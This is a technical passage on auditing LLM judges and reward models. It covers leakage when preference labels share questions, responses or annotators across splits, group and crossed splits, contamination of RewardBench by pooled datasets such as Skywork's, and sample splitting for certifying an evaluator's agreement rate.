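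The same study uses the labels less carefully in a second result. Before the examples were added to the prompt, Gemini was half a point stricter than the experts on completeness in seven cases. Afterwards it was stricter in five, and the average deviation shrank from −0.12 to −0.08. Those averages work out only if they cover all 30 questions, including the 20 that were available as examples. The finished prompt contains eight of those 20 with their scores, so the two disagreements that disappeared may have been on questions whose scores the judge had already been given.

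### Larger searches and separate test labels

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues used separate labels for training, validation and testing when they tuned judges that grade student essays. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), a model read its scoring errors on batches of 10 training essays and rewrote its rubric, up to 10 times. The procedure kept a new rubric only if it raised weighted kappa on 100 validation essays. On the test essays, four of the five models improved on one collection, ASAP, but only two of the five improved on another, TOEFL11. For the other three, the validation score could not have fallen and quite possibly rose.

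The ASAP results show that tuning can produce real gains. One model's kappa rose by 0.47 on test essays that were not used to choose its rubric. TOEFL11 left less room for improvement because the judges already agreed fairly well with its three coarse grades.

In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) ran a much bigger search, combining seven models with 80 prompts and several settings to get 4,480 judges. They compared each judge's verdicts with human choices between two responses. All 4,480 judges were tested on 400 instructions, the best 1,200 judges on 1,200 instructions, and the best 400 of those on 3,548. They then tested the best small, medium and large judges on 3,000 instructions that had not influenced the search. These three agreed with people 45%, 47% and 49% of the time. Guessing at random among the two responses and a tie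 would give 33%.

The formula for the best of many candidates shows why the final stage needed so many labels. At 45% agreement, a score on 400 instructions has a standard error of 2.5 points. If all 4,480 judges had been equally good and made independent mistakes, the best would have looked about 9 points better than it was. For the best of 400 judges on 3,548 instructions, the same calculation gives an inflation of 2.5 points. The real inflation was probably smaller at both stages, because many of the judges shared a model or most of a prompt. Salinas and colleagues didn't need to estimate it, because they reported the figures from the 3,000 unused instructions.

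Selecting on the test labels can be almost harmless when there are few candidates and many labels. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tuned judges of shopping chatbots from two starting points and reported whichever did better on 1,941 test turns (*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*). If the two judges were equally good, with percent agreement near 50%, choosing the better one would add at most about 0.6 points on average. The improvements they report are far larger. In one case, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, went from −0.762 to 0.746.

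The same group's *PromptOps* (2026) updates a judge's prompt repeatedly as labelled conversations arrive. One of its methods writes 12 new rubrics, tests them alongside the current one on a small batch of past conversations and keeps the best of the 13. The winner's score on that batch is inflated for all the reasons above. But the study measures each prompt's error on conversations that come after the update, so a lucky win on the batch doesn't lower the measured error.

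## Shared questions, responses and annotators across a split

A developer can keep the audit labels out of every tuning decision and still get an inflated figure, because preference labels come in clusters. One question can yield dozens of response pairs, the same response can appear in several of them, and one annotator may label thousands of items. A random split of the labels puts parts of most clusters in both the training and audit sets. The evaluator can then get audit labels right by using what it learned from related training labels, which it could not do with a new question or a new annotator.

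### A small dataset that leaks

Suppose an annotator ranks three responses, A, B and C, to each of three questions. Each ranking gives three pairwise labels, and the developer keeps one label per question for the audit.

| Question | Ranking, best first | Training labels | Audit label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A beats B, B beats C | A beats C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B beats C, B beats A | C beats A |
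| 3 | C, A, B | C beats B, A beats B | C beats A |

No label is in both the training and audit sets, but every audit question and response also appears in training. An evaluator could ignore the text and give each response one point for each comparison it won in training, then pick the response with more points and toss a coin if they are tied. It would get question 1 right, because A has a point and C has none. On questions 2 and 3 the points are tied, so it would get one of the two right on average. Its expected agreement is 67%, but on new questions it would have to guess and would score 50% on average.

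With K responses per question and one random pair held out, the expected agreement of this evaluator is 1 − 1/K. The points separate the two held-out responses unless they are neighbours in the ranking. Neighbours make up 2/K of the pairs, and the coin flip is wrong for half of those on average. Expected agreement is therefore 75% with four responses per question and 89% with nine.

In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in as many as eight comparisons. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. Because these pairs share responses, an auditor also has reason to treat them as one unit.

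Splitting pairs at random rarely keeps an audit pair's question out of training. If a question has six pairs and each goes to the audit set with probability 0.2, then when one pair is in the audit set, the chance that the other five are too is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects a leak of this kind in an earlier version of the same study. Kirin trained small classifiers to tell from a language model's internal states which of two replies a person had preferred, using human choices from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In the first version, each pair produced two rows: the difference between the two replies' internal states, and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin split the rows at random, so test rows were often sign-reversed copies of training rows, and a linear classifier that fits one also fits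 the other. Accuracy was 84.5% with this split and 61.5% when Kirin split by pair. The versions also differ in other ways, such as the number of test examples, so the leak may not explain all 23 points.

A second classifier, which labelled one reply at a time, scored 21.75% in the first version, far below the 50% expected from guessing. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training data with the opposite label. The classifier gave the test reply the label it had learned for that conversation, which was wrong. When both replies in each pair were kept on the same side of the split, it scored 54.9%. Kirin originally published the low score as a finding about how models represent preference.

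### The group split

A group split assigns whole groups of labels to one side of the split, so that all items sharing a question, source or annotator stay together. The developer gives every label a group identifier, draws groups at random for the audit set, and counts the groups that appear on both sides. Kirin points out that this count must be zero.

How to group the data before splitting depends on how the data arose. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, split the data for 42 preference-prediction tasks by context, such as the prompt or question. The InstructGPT team split its prompts by customer, since one customer's prompts tend to resemble each other. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, gives the medical example of keeping all samples from one patient on the same side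 of the split. Putting members of a group on both sides is one of several kinds of leakage that scientists have had to correct. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 reviews of errors from 17 fields. Every review reported leakage, and the errors affected 329 papers in total.

Grouping also affects the error bar, because labels on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. So 600 labels from 100 questions carry less information than 600 labels from 600 questions. If the correlation within a question is 0.3, six labels per question multiply the variance by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, and the 600 labels give about the same precision as 240 independent ones.

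### Judges tested on seen and unseen questions

Kirin's correction changed several things at once. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of shared questions by testing judges on new responses to questions they had or hadn't seen in training.

The main dataset was DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. Several language models wrote 20 responses to each problem, and each item paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model. The labels therefore come from the known answers rather than from human preferences.

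The team fine-tuned three models as judges, using three recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the judge to imitate correct evaluations written by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to favour GPT-4o's correct evaluations over its incorrect ones. The third recipe combined the two. Each judge learned from about 70,000 items, with responses from either older, weaker models or newer, stronger ones. The three models, three recipes and two sources of responses produced 18 judges.

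Each judge then evaluated about 2,500 items with problems from its training data and about 2,500 with new problems. All the responses were new. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right response in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from seen to unseen problems. The "untrained" column gives the same comparison for each model before fine-tuning.

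| Judge | Responses | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | older | −1.7 | −2.1 | −4.5 | −4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | newer | −0.7 | −4.2 | −2.8 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | older | −0.1 | −2.1 | −4.6 | −4.7 |
| Ministral-8B | newer | +0.4 | +0.6 | −5.5 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | older | −0.3 | −4.7 | −8.0 | −5.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | newer | +0.3 | −2.4 | −9.4 | −10.2 |

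Accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average across all 18. The untrained models did almost as well on the unseen problems as on the seen ones, so most of the drop must come from training on the questions, not from the unseen problems being harder. Because a maths problem has one right answer, a judge that has seen the problem several times can probably recall the answer and pick the response that reaches it without checking the reasoning.

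The judge with the highest accuracy on seen problems had the largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1% on new problems. Before fine-tuning, it scored about 38% on both sets. An audit on seen problems would therefore have measured a gain of 44 points from training, when the gain on new problems was 33. SFT alone improved the judges least in most cases and had the smallest average drop, at 2.5 points.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, scores fell in all 12 comparisons, by about 1 to 4.5 points. The untrained models' scores fell by up to 1.4 points, so harder questions may explain some of the smaller drops.

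The size of the effect with human preferences is hard to predict. A request for a poem has no single answer to remember, so having seen the question in training should help the evaluator less. But a random split of preference labels usually shares responses as well as questions, as in the toy dataset, and this could make the effect larger than in the study by Singh and colleagues, which excluded shared responses.

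The study also took judges trained on older models' responses and tested them on newer models' responses, this time using only unseen problems. All nine lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Untrained models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the same change. The average loss was about 3.6 points for the trained judges and 3.5 for the untrained ones, so the newer responses were probably just harder to judge. The retraining results are better evidence that the source of the responses matters. On the newer responses, judges trained on newer models' responses beat those trained on older ones in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

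### Near copies and splits by date

Grouping questions by exact wording misses those that differ by only a few words. Training the evaluator on older labels and auditing it on newer ones does not remove these near-duplicates either.

Arena runs a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 of these comparisons from May to December 2024. It represents each prompt as a vector and counts two prompts as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.7, a threshold chosen by reading examples. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day. If a developer trained an evaluator on all the votes through one day and audited it on the next day's votes, roughly a quarter of the audit prompts would have a duplicate among the training prompts.

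Some of the repeats are greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data. Others are well-known trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", which visitors ask again whenever a new model comes out. Many visitors also put the same prompt to several pairs of models on the same day. Splitting the data between two days keeps most of these same-day repeats on one side of the split, whereas a random split would scatter them across both.

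To remove near copies, a developer can cluster prompts by similarity and treat each cluster as one group. Copies of public benchmark items in training data need a separate search because they come from outside the dataset. Whether to remove near copies depends on what the audit is meant to show. Visitors will keep asking about strawberries, so an audit of performance on next month's traffic should include such prompts at their natural rate, but an audit of performance on unfamiliar questions should leave them out.

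### Annotators on both sides

An evaluator can also learn the habits of particular annotators. Suppose one person labels most of the coding questions and nearly always prefers the longer answer. A reward model trained on those labels learns to favour long answers to coding questions. It will agree with that person's audit labels even on new questions, but it might agree less with someone else's.

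In 2022, the InstructGPT team measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on having the same labellers in training and testing. The team, which had hired about 40 contractors, divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five. The models predicted the preferences of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time (± 0.9), compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) for labellers in the training set. Switching to new people therefore lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points, and by less if the 72.4% includes comparisons the models had trained on. For comparison, the training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

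The labellers in that experiment had all passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, which probably kept the gap small. The later PRISM dataset is more varied, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries who wrote their own prompts and rated the answers. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on 1,113 of them and reports 64.0% accuracy on pairs from 278 others. There is no matching figure for participants seen in training, so this result does not show how much the change of people reduced accuracy.

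In the main experiment, Raj fitted a slope and an offset to each participant's ratings, to account for differences in how people use the 0–100 scale, and pulled each person's values towards the average. The typical error in predicting a participant's other ratings fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. The share of pairs that the model ordered correctly did not change, because an adjustment with a positive slope doesn't reorder a person's scores. This suggests that an audit that compares numerical ratings can gain from annotator overlap in a way that an audit of pairwise choices cannot.

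Annotators can also differ by group. Verhoeven and colleagues measured how much reward models memorise and looked for what predicted it. In one of their two datasets, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from participants with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these participants had joined in a second recruitment wave, and they did not differ from the others in their English or their choice of topics. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised a feature of how the dataset was built, and recommend holding out whole groups of users, or all the responses from particular models.

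Research on other kinds of annotation supports holding out groups of annotators. *Cascading Biases* (2022) studied annotators who take shortcuts when producing reading-comprehension data. Models trained on a random subset of annotators and tested on the rest scored 87.4%, compared with 87.1% for a split that ignored annotators. When the training data came from the fastest third of annotators, accuracy on the others was 84.3%. In this dataset, the score fell only when the training and test annotators differed systematically.

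Two older studies found larger problems. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), models failed to generalise to examples from unseen annotators in language-understanding datasets. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) found that accuracy on questions about videos tended to fall when different people annotated the training and validation sets, and it recommends keeping the two groups of annotators separate. But the annotators in both studies wrote the examples, so holding out an annotator also held out that person's topics and phrasing. Someone who only chooses between two finished responses leaves less of themselves in the data. PRISM is closer to the older studies, since its participants wrote the prompts.

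If many annotators label the same questions, a developer may need to split the data by both annotator and question. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) did this for about 110,000 simulated preferences by splitting users and response pairs separately. Splitting both ways leaves fewer labels for training and auditing. If a developer holds out 20% of annotators and 20% of questions, only 4% of the labels combine a new annotator with a new question, and 64% remain for training. The other 32% are unsuitable for the strictest audit, but the developer can use them to measure the effects of new annotators and new questions separately, since 16% combine new annotators with familiar questions and 16% combine familiar annotators with new questions.

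### Leakage and narrow scope

An evaluator can do well on its own test set and badly elsewhere even if no training data leaked into the audit. Its agreement figure may be correct for the kind of item in the test set but be weak evidence about other kinds.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested four fine-tuned judges on their own and each other's test sets and compared them with GPT-4. All four were built on early open models, and judges built on today's models would score differently, but the pattern is still informative. The first three columns show percent agreement with the labels. The last shows a correlation, because the Prometheus test requires scores.

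| Judge | JudgeLM test (GPT-4 labels) | PandaLM test (human labels) | Auto-J test (human labels) | Prometheus test (GPT-4 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | **82.4** | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | **69.0** | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | **53.6** | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | **0.86** |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Bold marks each judge's own test set. On the other test sets, every judge scored below GPT-4, often by a wide margin. Prometheus's score fell the most, partly because it was trained to score single responses and the other tests require comparisons. A variant that graded twice scored between 45% and 54% on those tests.

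Judges did best on their own tests when the labels came from the model they had learned to imitate. GPT-4 labeled the tests for JudgeLM and Prometheus, which had both learned to imitate it. JudgeLM came within 2 points of GPT-4, and Prometheus beat it. On the two tests with human labels, the judges were behind GPT-4 by 6.8 and 3.3 points. PandaLM also did worse on its own test than Auto-J, which had trained on different data.

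Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a judge into a classifier for one task. They trained a model 20 times smaller on JudgeLM's data, and it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test. They also tested the fine-tuned judges on four sets of trick items where the worse response looks more polished. None exceeded 47% on any set, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

All of this can happen without leakage. To distinguish leakage from narrow scope, an auditor can collect new questions from the same source as the original test set and have the same kind of annotator label them. If leakage inflated the evaluator's score, the score will be lower on these new items. If the score drops only on items from another source, the evaluator's scope is narrow. Singh and colleagues found a drop on unseen problems from the same collection, so by this standard it counts as leakage if the developer had claimed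 to measure performance on new problems.

### Matching the split to the use

The right split depends on how the judge will be used, and a less strict one is sometimes better. A company might use a judge to check each new version of its chatbot on the same 500 questions. Training the judge on those questions is sensible because it won't be used on any others, and a question-level group split would understate how well it works. The audit needs new responses to those questions, ideally from a chatbot version whose responses were not in the judge's training data. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the relevant figure would be 81.3% for this use and 71.1% for a judge that has to handle new problems.

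The same reasoning applies to annotators. If a judge stands in for three in-house experts, the audit should compare it with new labels from those three. Holding one of them out would test whether the judge generalizes to other annotators, which it doesn't need to do. If the judge stands in for the public, the audit needs labels from people who contributed nothing to the tuning set.

| What the evaluator will meet in use | Suitable audit set |
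|---|---|
| New responses to a fixed list of questions | Familiar questions, with new responses |
| Responses from new AI models | All responses from some models held out |
| Next month's traffic from the same users | Labels from after a cut-off date, repeats included |
| Unfamiliar questions | Questions held out, with near copies grouped |
| The preferences of new people | Annotators held out |
| New people and unfamiliar questions | A crossed split |
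| A new subject, language or format | New labels from that setting |

Splitting the existing labels can cover every row except the last. Developers who don't know how others will use an evaluator, such as those who publish a reward model, can't choose a single row. They can report agreement for several splits from the same data if they retrain the evaluator for each one. If a published model has already trained on every question and annotator, auditing it requires new labels for every row.

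## Public preference data and contaminated reward model benchmarks

A careful group split doesn't help if the evaluator was trained on the audit items from another source. Developers often audit reward models on public benchmarks, and copies of public items end up in training data. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or near copies of them, in an evaluator's training data.

Contamination can happen without anyone intending it. Benchmark builders publish their items so that others can reproduce the scores, web pages quote the items, and companies that train language models collect those pages. Lambert adds that people paste benchmark questions into chatbots, and these can end up in the training data of later models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, also describes contamination through synthetic data built from benchmark problems and through public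 datasets that include a benchmark's evaluation items. Preference data is particularly exposed because developers often make new collections by pooling old ones, so a benchmark prompt in one collection spreads to many others.

### The Skywork overlap of 2024

RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2024, was the first public benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 items in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a public leaderboard ranks reward models by how often they score the better response higher.

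Later that year, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Skywork AI pooled seven public datasets into about 80,000 preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward* describes the two reward models they trained on these pairs. The larger, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench with 93.8%. Human annotators had labelled only 17% of the pairs. Another 73% came from Magpie datasets, which an older reward model had labelled.

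Magpie is a method for getting a chat model to write its own training questions. The developer gives the model the opening of a conversation without the user's question, and the model fills in something a user might ask. Because the developer doesn't supply any benchmark questions, there seemed to be little risk that the model would produce them.

The RewardBench team nevertheless found an overlap. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, a short note with code, Lambert compared the prompts in the two datasets. The script flags a training prompt if it shares any n-gram, here a run of 7 to 13 consecutive words, with a RewardBench prompt. It flagged 5,402 training prompts, 6.6% of the collection, which matched 673 RewardBench prompts. The script counts a benchmark prompt again for each source it matches, so the number of distinct prompts may be lower. Of the 673 matches, 530 were maths or programming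 problems.

Almost all the flagged training prompts came from one Magpie dataset, which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had generated. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts and that Magpie had then extracted them from the model, but did not trace individual prompts. Some of the overlap probably arose because RewardBench reused prompts from LLMBar, an earlier benchmark, and some of those had come from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

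The Skywork team removed the flagged pairs from that Magpie dataset and released the remaining 77,000 or so as version 0.2. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes the RewardBench score of a model trained on this version as decontaminated, but 445 flagged pairs remained in other parts of the collection and matched 460 RewardBench prompts. The team had removed 92% of the flagged training pairs, but these accounted for less than a third of the RewardBench prompts with matches.

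When the team retrained both models on version 0.2, the larger model's score rose from 93.8% to 94.3% and the smaller model's from 92.5% to 93.1%. In the reasoning category, which contains the maths and programming items and so most of the matches, the scores rose by 2.0 and 0.5 points. Removing the remaining flagged pairs made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs had trained the models on preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. There is no sign that the overlap had inflated the scores, but the overall gains are too small to show that cleaning helped. The sampling error of a 94% score on this benchmark is about 0.4 points, and the team also changed how it decided when to stop training.

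One likely reason is that only the prompts had leaked. Llama generated the responses in the Magpie pairs and another reward model judged them, so the training data did not contain RewardBench's own comparisons. Contamination that includes the answers can have a much larger effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three full copies of six benchmarks to a language model's training data raised its average score on them from 42.5% to 53.3%. That model answered questions rather than judging responses, but a reward model trained on a benchmark's labelled pairs would have a similar advantage.

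The amount of overlap also predicted scores poorly. Preference 700K, an older pooled collection, had 15,349 prompts flagged as matching 800 RewardBench prompts, but models the Skywork team trained on it scored only 86.9% and 88.1%.

A collection cleaned against one benchmark can still overlap with others. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) started with 77,004 pairs from version 0.2 and had 66,850 left after removing those that overlapped with three newer benchmarks.

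### Why RewardBench 2 scores are lower

The surest way to avoid prompts already in public datasets is to write or collect new ones. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They also removed every prompt that overlapped with any of 20 widely used evaluations. The benchmark has about 1,900 items in six domains, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*.

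Judging by the two versions of the Skywork models, those 20 points are probably not the amount by which contamination had inflated the old scores.

| Evaluator | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, original data | 93.8 | 75.8 | −18.0 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | −19.0 |
| Skywork 8B, original data | 92.5 | 73.1 | −19.4 |
| Skywork 8B, version 0.2 | 93.1 | 71.7 | −21.4 |
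| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | −21.8 |

The models trained on the flagged pairs lost slightly less on the new prompts than the models trained without them. If those pairs had inflated the old scores, the models trained on them should have lost more. GPT-4o, a general model that the Skywork team did not help train, lost the most. All five models could have seen RewardBench items in some other way, but the similar drops suggest that the new prompts are harder.

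Part of RewardBench 2's difficulty comes from its format. On most items, the evaluator has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two responses. Suppose a reward model scores the correct response above any given wrong one 94% of the time. If its three comparisons on an item were independent, it would rank the correct response first on 0.94³, or 83%, of items. The change of format would then lower its score by 11 points even without contamination. The real drop is probably smaller, because all three comparisons involve the same correct response, and a model that underrates it may get all three wrong.

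The subject matter also changed. The original Skywork 27B model scored 94.2% on safety and 93.2% on Focus, a domain that tests whether a response stays on topic. It scored 73.7% on factual accuracy, 70.5% on maths and 40.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues modelled Focus on RewardBench's hard chat items, where the same model had scored 91.4%. Its score therefore did not fall on the most similar material, even with new prompts and twice as many responses.

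To measure contamination, an auditor would need new prompts with two responses each, built by the original procedure and about as hard as the old ones. RewardBench 2 was not designed for that, but its results hint at another problem. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks tracked each other more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for outside developers' models. They suggest that outside developers may have been optimising for the original RewardBench. That would inflate scores in the same way as choosing an evaluator's prompt by its score on the audit labels, even if no benchmark item entered the training data.

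### Wang's test of Skywork-Reward-V2

In July 2025, the Skywork team released its second series of reward models, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025). The team gathered 40 million public preference pairs, selected 26 million, and used them to train eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The team also trained the flagship model on some of the 14 million discarded pairs, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses. The flagship outscored every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks in the paper, often by a wide margin.

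Zhilin Wang, the first author of *HelpSteer3-Preference* and a developer of rival reward models, thought the results were too good to be true. The team behind them had not released its training data, so outsiders could not repeat Lambert's check. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, a blog post from the same month, Wang looked for signs of overfitting using only the finished models.

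The test used the answer format of JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult response pairs. Its 154 knowledge items are multiple-choice questions, and each prompt ends by asking for the answer letter five times in a row, such as KKKKK, so that a program can find it. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still gave its answer letter once, so the correct response in each pair stayed the same. A reward model that judges content should score about the same after the change, whereas one that has learned JudgeBench's format should score lower.

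| Skywork model | Original items | Edited items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 flagship (Llama 8B, extra pairs) | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024 model, Llama 8B, original data | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 model, Llama 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The sibling models all lost about 5 points, which suggests that the edit made the items slightly harder for any reward model, perhaps because the repeated letters had made the answer easier to spot. The flagship lost 8 to 9 points more than its siblings. The extra training pairs had put it 5.8 points ahead of the second Llama model on the original items, but it was 3.2 points behind on the edited ones.

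With only 154 items, each verdict is worth 0.65 points. The flagship's drop is a net loss of 21 verdicts, compared with 7 for the second Llama model. The statistical strength of this 14-verdict difference depends on how many verdicts also changed from wrong to right, which Wang does not report. The difference is nearly three standard errors if none did, and a little under two if ten did for the flagship and five for the second Llama model. Wang also chose the test after becoming suspicious of the results, and says that the design is imperfect.

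Even if the difference is real, the flagship could have come to depend on the format by training on JudgeBench items or on other questions with the same instruction. Wang concludes that the model "possibly (but not definitively)" trained on benchmark data.

### The Skywork team's account

The March 2026 revision of the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper reports that the team used Lambert's script to remove every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt from any of its benchmarks. About 23% of the flagged pairs were false positives. The team later searched both prompts and responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, using a language model to filter out common phrases. According to Liu and colleagues, none of the new matches was real contamination.

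This account makes Wang's result harder to explain. The instruction to repeat the letter is more than 13 words long, so the filter should have caught any training prompt that contained it. Some of these prompts may have survived if a reviewer dismissed the match as a stock phrase. The base Llama model's training data may also have included the format, but the second V2 model has the same base and lost only 4.6 points. Outsiders cannot choose between these explanations without the training data.

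The revision also reports two tests that don't depend on public benchmarks for reward models. On a private set of human preferences, the second Llama model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The team also used the second Llama model to train a chat model, which averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when they used the 27B model from 2024. These results are good evidence that the second Llama model is better than its predecessors. Neither test included the flagship, which Wang had singled out.

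RewardBench 2 offers some evidence about both. It came out about a month before the V2 models, and most of its prompts had not been public before. The flagship scored 86.5% on it and the second Llama model 84.1%, while the 8B models from 2024 scored 73.1% and 71.7%. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain most of the series' improvement, although it could still have raised the flagship's JudgeBench score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the second Llama model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in March 2026.

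### What each detection method misses

Matching word sequences takes little compute and works well for exact copies, but the results depend on the sequence length. If a benchmark prompt is "Write a short poem about the sea for my grandmother's birthday", a seven-word filter flags "Write a short poem about the sea for my wedding speech", which is a different request, but misses "Compose a few verses on the ocean, my gran is turning 80", which is nearly the same one. A 13-word filter misses even an exact copy, because the prompt has only 11 words.

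*K2-Horizon* reduces false alarms by giving more weight to rare sequences and requiring a closer match for short items. The developers removed 88,625 documents, a tiny share of their data, based on the scan, but they warn that it cannot find paraphrased or translated items. Wang notes that multiple-choice questions can escape such filters if someone shuffles the options or writes "a." instead of "A)".

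To catch paraphrases, developers can compare texts by vector similarity, as Arena did with its prompts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines this with matches of 8 and 13 words, then uses a language model to decide whether the closest candidates are contamination. The procedure compares training prompts with benchmark questions but does not check the training responses. This is a serious gap for reward models, because their benchmarks test the comparison between two responses. *IronLLM* (2026) uses a similar combination of methods and counts a sample as contaminated only if it has the same meaning and asks for the same answer as a benchmark item. Removing the contaminated samples changed most of that model's benchmark scores very little.

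All these searches require access to the training data. An auditor with only the finished model can change the benchmark items instead, as Wang did. *reWordBench* (2025) does this on a larger scale, rewriting RewardBench items in ways that should not change which response is better. Leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy, and some did worse than guessing. The Skywork 27B model trained on version 0.2 reversed one of its preferences when only a few words changed.

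A drop of this kind can come from contamination or from a model's general sensitivity to wording. Lambert warns that large swings on altered benchmarks do not confirm contamination. *reWordBench* supports the second explanation, since training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores also made it more robust to other kinds of change. Comparing sibling models, as Wang did, helps separate the two explanations, because general sensitivity should affect siblings about equally.

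Altered items can also miss real contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer will probably still recognise the question when the formatting changes. Wang's edit left the questions intact, so it could detect reliance on the five-letter format but not memorised answers.

If benchmark items really are new, there is no need to search for copies of them. Malik and colleagues list eight earlier benchmarks for reward models, and only one of them used unseen prompts. Most of the others reused prompts from existing evaluations, so even a recent benchmark can contain questions that have been online for years. A benchmark's release date is therefore only a rough safeguard. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) relies on release dates, choosing benchmarks that came out no more than a month before the language model it started from.

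*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a fixed benchmark that is clean at release can become contaminated once its problems enter training data. Some benchmarks keep adding problems and score each model only on those that appeared after its training data ends, and others keep their items private. RewardBench 2 does neither, and its items have been public since June 2025, so an auditor can count them as unseen only for models whose training data ends before then.

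## Sample splitting and cross-fitting to certify an evaluator

A developer with previously unused labels has to decide how to divide them between tuning, which improves the evaluator, and the audit, where more labels make the agreement figure more precise. Sample splitting divides the labels once, into a tuning set and an audit set. Cross-fitting rotates the division, so that each label helps build some versions of the evaluator and test another.

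### A single split

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels, builds an evaluator f with 800 of them and audits it on the other 200. Once f is finished, the audit labels cannot change it. Given the tuning set, f is a fixed function and every audit item is a fresh draw from the population. So f matches each audit label with probability A(f), the quantity that the audit should estimate:

E[agreement on the audit set | tuning set] = A(f).

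In Efron's formula, the covariance between verdict and label is zero for the 200 audit items, because their labels could not influence the verdicts. This holds however the developer used the 800 tuning labels. Even if the evaluator were a lookup table that had memorised all 800, its score on the 200 would be correct on average. The audit items must resemble the items the evaluator will be used on, so the split should keep each appropriate group of items on one side.

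The usual standard error, √(A(1 − A)/m) for agreement rate A and m audit labels, is also valid. If agreement is near 77%, 200 labels give a standard error of 3.0 points, so the true figure could easily be 5 points higher or lower. With all 1,000 labels, the standard error would be 1.3 points. Splitting the labels therefore leaves the developer with an evaluator built on fewer labels and a less precise audit.

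Tuning a prompt can require splitting the labels further. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends using 10–20% of the labels to explore prompts freely, 40–60% to choose among a fixed list of candidates, and 20–30% to measure the chosen prompt's performance. With 1,000 labels, that leaves 200 to 300 for the audit. Zhu and colleagues call the design of judge panels "a finite-label accounting problem" because every extra judge also uses up labels for fitting and validation.

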